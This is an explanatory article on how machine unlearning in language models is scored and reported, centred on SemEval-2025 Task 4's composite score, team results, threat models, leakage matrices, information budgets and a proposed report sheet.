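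For the stories and real biographies, Mixtral wrote the questions and three other language models answered them using the document. The organisers kept only the questions that all three answered correctly. This confirms that the document contains the answer, but a model might still be able to guess it without the document.

The email addresses are easy to guess because every invented person's address has the form firstname_lastname@me.com. A model trained only on the retained biographies could learn this pattern and give a forgotten person's address correctly, so it might answer a fifth of the questions about forgotten people. Two of the three leading teams got a perfect forget score on these questions, so their models failed to give even the guessable addresses.

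### Running the code on hidden documents

The organisers published part of the documents in September 2024 and kept the rest private. Teams developed their methods on the public part and submitted code instead of a finished model. The organisers ran the code on the private documents, with a time limit, and tested the resulting model. Each team could submit up to five versions, and the best one counted.

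Keeping documents private prevented teams from tuning a method to the particular facts in the test. Teams still knew the formats, which Thaker and colleagues recommend hiding, because the private documents came with the same kinds of completions and questions as the public ones.

The organisers also kept the private documents secret because a team could otherwise have trained OLMo on the retained ones alone and submitted the result, which would have scored well without any unlearning. But that model is close to the retain model that the organisers describe as too expensive to produce. They could have trained such a model themselves and published its score as a reference for the invented stories and people, which were not in OLMo's earlier training data. The comparison would have been flawed for the real people, because that data already included their biographies.

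### One score worked by hand

The final score is an ordinary average of three parts:

final score = (task score + privacy score + MMLU accuracy) / 3.

The task score is the harmonic mean of twelve results, one for each combination of document type (three), format (two) and set (forget or retain). The organisers subtract the forget-set results from 1 so that higher is always better. These are the twelve results for the winning team, AILS-NTUA, on the larger model.

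| | Stories | Invented people | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set, completions | 0.963 | 0.986 | 0.979 |
| Forget set, questions | 0.966 | 0.998 | 0.951 |
| Retain set, completions | 0.493 | 0.995 | 0.556 |
| Retain set, questions | 0.758 | 0.990 | 0.844 |

The reciprocals of the six forget scores add up to 6.16 and those of the six retain scores to 8.35, so

task score = 12 / (6.16 + 8.35) = 0.827.

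The privacy score uses a membership inference test that compares forgotten biographies of real people with similar ones the model has not seen:

privacy score = 1 − 2 · |AUC − 0.5|.

It is 1 when the test does no better than chance and 0 when it separates the two groups perfectly. AILS-NTUA's was 0.847, and its MMLU accuracy was 0.443. The final score is therefore

(0.827 + 0.847 + 0.443) / 3 = 0.706.

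The next table lists the five leading teams on the larger model and a disqualified entry. The last row is a calculation for the target model, which had memorised everything before unlearning.

| Team | Task score | Privacy | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 |
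| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0.000 | 0.481 | 0.326 |
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |
| No unlearning | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.494 | 0.165 |

AILS-NTUA used gradient difference, but trained only a small set of added weights and mixed each batch of forget data with a larger amount of retained data. It also won on the smaller model, with a score of 0.688. ZJUKLAB merged a model that had forgotten too much with one that had forgotten too little.

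### The minimum for utility

SHA256 had the highest final score on the larger model, but the organisers disqualified it because its MMLU accuracy was below 0.371, which is 75% of the target model's. Its accuracy was 0.275, barely better than random guessing among four options. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), the team's own paper, reports a 46% loss in MMLU accuracy.

The rule was necessary because the final score is an ordinary average. Suppose gradient ascent has ruined a model, so that it assigns every text the same low probability. Its task score is 0 because it has forgotten the retained documents too. But its privacy score is 1 because the membership test can't distinguish between texts, and guessing on MMLU gives it 0.25. Its final score would be 0.42, enough for fourth place.

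Even without a minimum, a harmonic mean of the three parts would give the ruined model zero and SHA256 0.52, behind AILS-NTUA at 0.65. ZJUKLAB would drop from second to fourth among the eligible teams.

The minimum seems to have changed how teams tuned their methods. Most submissions stayed above it, and Ramakrishna and colleagues suspect that teams deliberately stopped unlearning before their models fell below it. The organisers set no minimum for the smaller model because its accuracy was close to chance before unlearning. SHA256 came second on that model, with a score of 0.652.

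### What one number hides

Readers can't tell from AILS-NTUA's score of 0.706 that its model had lost much of what it should have kept. The target model could recite the retained stories perfectly, while the winning model's completions overlapped with them by only 0.493. The organisers also mention a report that the winning model produced garbage for certain prompts, a problem that none of the three parts of the score measures.

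The privacy score also doesn't show whether the AUC is above or below 0.5. A score of 0.847 corresponds to an AUC of either 0.58 or 0.42. In the first case the forgotten texts are still slightly familiar to the model, and in the second they are unusually unfamiliar, which calls for the opposite correction. MUSE distinguishes the two with a plus or minus sign on its privacy measure. SemEval's measure also uses 0.5 as its target, although a retain model's AUC may differ from 0.5.

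ZJUKLAB's result was hard to interpret even with all three parts of the score. Its high task score suggests the facts were gone, but its privacy score of 0.048 means the membership test could identify the forgotten biographies almost perfectly. The organisers concluded that the information was still partly in the weights, though excessive forgetting could produce the same privacy score. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), the team's own paper, argues that membership inference and ROUGE are not enough to show whether unlearning succeeded.

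Publishing the component results also lets readers find mistakes they couldn't find from the final scores alone. In the organisers' detailed breakdown, the twelve results listed for ZJUKLAB have a harmonic mean of 0.834, which is YNU's task score, and those listed for YNU give ZJUKLAB's 0.944. The two rows are almost certainly swapped.

### Stating the threat model

Even when a paper publishes every part of a score, readers still don't know the conditions under which it applies. Thaker and colleagues found that most unlearning papers don't specify what kind of adversary their method should withstand. They propose four things a paper could specify.

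| What to specify | A weak adversary | A strong adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Asks ordinary questions about the subject | Enters any text, including strings found by an optimiser |
| Weights | Can use the model only through a company's service | Can download the model and train it further |
| Output | Sees one fixed answer per question | Sees the probability of every token and can ask without limit |
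| Versions | Has only the unlearned model | Also has the model from before unlearning |

The last item matters because someone with both versions can compare their answers, and the answers that changed point to what the company removed.

Without a stated threat model, reviewers tend to ask for every method to be tested against every known attack. Thaker and colleagues consider this unfair, since a method built to withstand arbitrary text may reasonably lose more utility than one meant for ordinary users. They add that the threat model's assumptions should be realistic. For example, a company can keep its weights private but has much less control over what people type.

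SemEval's score combines tests that rest on different, unstated assumptions about what an adversary can get from the model. The completions and questions require only the model's text, but the membership test requires the probability of each token, which a chat service may not reveal. A company that releases only text might therefore give the privacy score less weight than it has in the ranking.

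### A leakage matrix and an information budget

The threat model specifies what people may ask, so the results should cover the formats they would use. Feng and colleagues recommend a cross-format leakage matrix, a table that shows how much of the forgotten material a model reveals in each format. In one of their tests on WMDP's biology questions, an attack raised accuracy to 53.9% when the model had to choose a letter, but only to 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Reporting only one of these figures would misrepresent the attack.

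They also want researchers to disclose how much information the test itself supplies. The attack in that example puts a string of 100 tokens, found by an optimiser, in front of every question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry

100 · log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

There are about 1,300 questions with four options each, and an answer to one of them takes two bits. The answers to 55% of them therefore take

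1,300 · 2 · 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

So the string is long enough, in principle, to contain all the answers that the attack appears to recover.

That calculation gives only an upper limit. The optimiser in the original attack worked with fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to the other answers. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a copy of a small Llama model until it had memorised the whole test, then used that copy and seven questions to find a string. Putting the string before each question raised the ordinary Llama's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, although nobody had removed any knowledge from that model.

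They conclude that a prompt can add knowledge. The string may instead have made the model better at multiple-choice questions in general, and testing it on another subject would help to decide between the two explanations. Either way, the string raised the score of a model that had not undergone unlearning by 14 points, so a similar rise in an unlearned model is poor evidence that knowledge survived.

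An information budget would let readers weigh such results. Feng and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which training an RMU model on five retained samples raised its accuracy on the forgotten biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, almost the original level. The five samples didn't contain the answers and gave very little information about them, so this recovery is much stronger evidence that the knowledge was still in the model than recovery after long training would be. They admit that their method of counting bits is crude and leave the choice of a better unit to others.

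### Requests over time

A deletion request is rarely the last one. Xu and colleagues call for researchers to state four things about the requests in an experiment:

- the unit, such as a record, a person or a subject
- the order in which the requests arrive
- how far they overlap
- how long afterwards the researcher keeps testing

Suppose a company makes a model unlearn facts about Tilda Marrow, the invented botanist, in March and facts about one of her colleagues in April. The second round of unlearning could damage what the model knows about other botanists, or it could make the model recall Marrow's birthplace again. A test in March would detect neither problem, and SemEval tests only a single round. Xu and colleagues point out that MUSE measures utility over a sequence of deletions but doesn't check whether earlier deletions still hold.

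Instead of a composite score, they propose a profile with six entries: how much of the target remains, damage to unrelated information, general utility, resistance to recovery, whether the removal lasts, and how many of the information's possible locations the researcher has checked. A report should also use limits set before the results are known and give the uncertainty of each figure.

The last entry in the profile can be a pair of percentages. If a company lists ten routes by which its system might reveal Marrow's birthplace, tests eight and finds no leak in six, it has tested 80% of the routes and 60% have passed. A single pass rate would not distinguish the two failed routes from the two that nobody tested. Xu and colleagues warn that these percentages depend on how the company divides the routes. Splitting one safe route into three would improve the result without making the system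 safer.

### Evidence for the person who asked

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, add a requirement from the user's side called auditability, meaning that the company should be able to provide evidence of the deletion. They propose a statistic for it but no format for records.

For each answer, the company calculates how much less likely the unlearned model finds it than the original model did:

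G = average over tokens of (log P_original − log P_unlearned).

Auditability is G's AUC in separating the forget set from the retain set. The researchers tested eleven methods on TOFU and found that none did well on all four of auditability, forgetting, retained knowledge and resistance to membership inference.

A high G is evidence that the model has changed, but not that the data are gone. For their own remedy, Tiwary and colleagues first train the unlearned model until G reaches about 6 on the forget set, meaning the typical probability of a token has fallen roughly 400-fold. Then they let the original model write the answers and use the unlearned one only to reject those with a high G. The audit result is almost perfect, but the company is still running the model that learned the data. The person who asked also has to trust the company's calculation of G, because it requires both models.

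### A composite for each paper

Researchers who propose new methods still define their own scores. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) ran their experiments in OpenUnlearning but used a harmonic mean of different measures on each benchmark rather than OpenUnlearning's composite score.

| Benchmark | Parts of the score |
|---|---|
| TOFU | Model utility, 1 − probability of the forgotten answer, 1 − ROUGE on the forget set |
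| MUSE | 1 − factual memory, 1 − verbatim memory, retained knowledge |
| KnowUndo (copyright and privacy) | 1 − ROUGE on the forget set, ROUGE on the retain set, MMLU |

A fourth composite uses grades from a language model. None of the four includes membership inference, which is one of the three parts of both the SemEval and OpenUnlearning scores. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report membership inference for TOFU as a separate result.

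On TOFU's 1% split with a small Llama model, BLADE scored 0.808 and the retain model 0.655. Their utility was nearly the same, but the retain model's answers overlapped more with the forgotten ones (0.414, compared with 0.038 for BLADE). The formula therefore ranks perfect unlearning too low, as OpenUnlearning's forgetting score does.

Changing the formula and settings can also greatly change a method's rank. SimNPO ranked first in OpenUnlearning's comparison, but on this split it came last of the eight methods, with 0.240. Much of the difference probably comes from tuning, since Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran SimNPO with the toolkit's default settings and it had hardly forgotten anything. A reader who saw only the two composite scores could not separate the effect of the settings from that of the formula.

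### A specimen report sheet

The sheet below combines these proposals and is not an existing standard. The rows on the adversary come from Thaker and colleagues, those on formats and supplied information from Feng and colleagues, and those on requests and later tests from Xu and colleagues. The entries describe ULD, the best overall method in *The Unlearning Mirage*. A dash means that no result was identified, not that the method failed.

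| Item | Entry for ULD |
|---|---|
| Target model | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Unit of the request | Two of RWKU's 200 famous people in each run |
| Order of requests and overlap between them | — |
| Retain model for comparison | None, because the facts come from pretraining |
| Questions the adversary may ask | Ordinary questions, including multi-hop ones |
| Access to the model | Questions only, judging by the tests |
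| Access to earlier versions | — |
| Information supplied by the test | Clues in the question, with no extra training |
| Forgotten facts, direct questions | 11.2% correct |
| Forgotten facts, three-hop questions | 28.1% correct |
| Forgotten facts, multiple choice alone | — |
| Facts one step from the person | 61.7% correct (average of all twelve methods) |
| Same relation, other people | 76.5% correct (average of all twelve methods) |
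| After relearning or 4-bit rounding | — |
| After later requests | — |
| Size of the test | 100 questions of each kind, three runs |

The dashes make it clear that ULD's scores are no evidence of how it would withstand an adversary who can download the weights.

Filling in such a sheet takes little time if the researcher has already run the tests, and entering a dash takes no effort. But readers may come to treat a sheet with many dashes as a bad result, which would encourage researchers to fill the rows with weak tests.

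### The case for a single score

None of these proposals appears to have become a common format. In September 2026, Xu and colleagues still found that differences in targets, access and test procedures limited comparisons between methods. The August paper on BLADE and the November paper on auditability each used their own set of measures.

A single score lets people compare 24 teams at a glance. When the organisers announce the formula in advance, teams also can't pick the measure on which they do best, whereas in a long report authors can put the most flattering row in the abstract. Including utility in the score discourages teams from forgetting by destroying the model. Some rankings also don't depend on small choices in measurement. Triantafillou and colleagues found that the order of the leading methods in the 2023 image competition remained stable when they varied how they measured forgetting.

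The objection to averaging is that it trades off things people may not want to trade off. In SemEval's formula, a gain of 0.1 in privacy offsets a loss of 0.1 on MMLU, and the organisers give no reason why a hospital and a newspaper should both accept that weighting. The formula also affects what teams neglect. Most teams scored close to zero on privacy and could still rank near the top.

A company deciding whether it has met a deletion request does not need a ranking, as a competition does. For that decision, Xu and colleagues propose setting separate limits beforehand on what remains of the target, the loss of utility and the damage to other information, and requiring that all three be met rather than averaging them. SemEval applied such a limit only to MMLU. If it had also required a privacy score of at least 0.5, AILS-NTUA would have been the only one of the five leading teams to pass.
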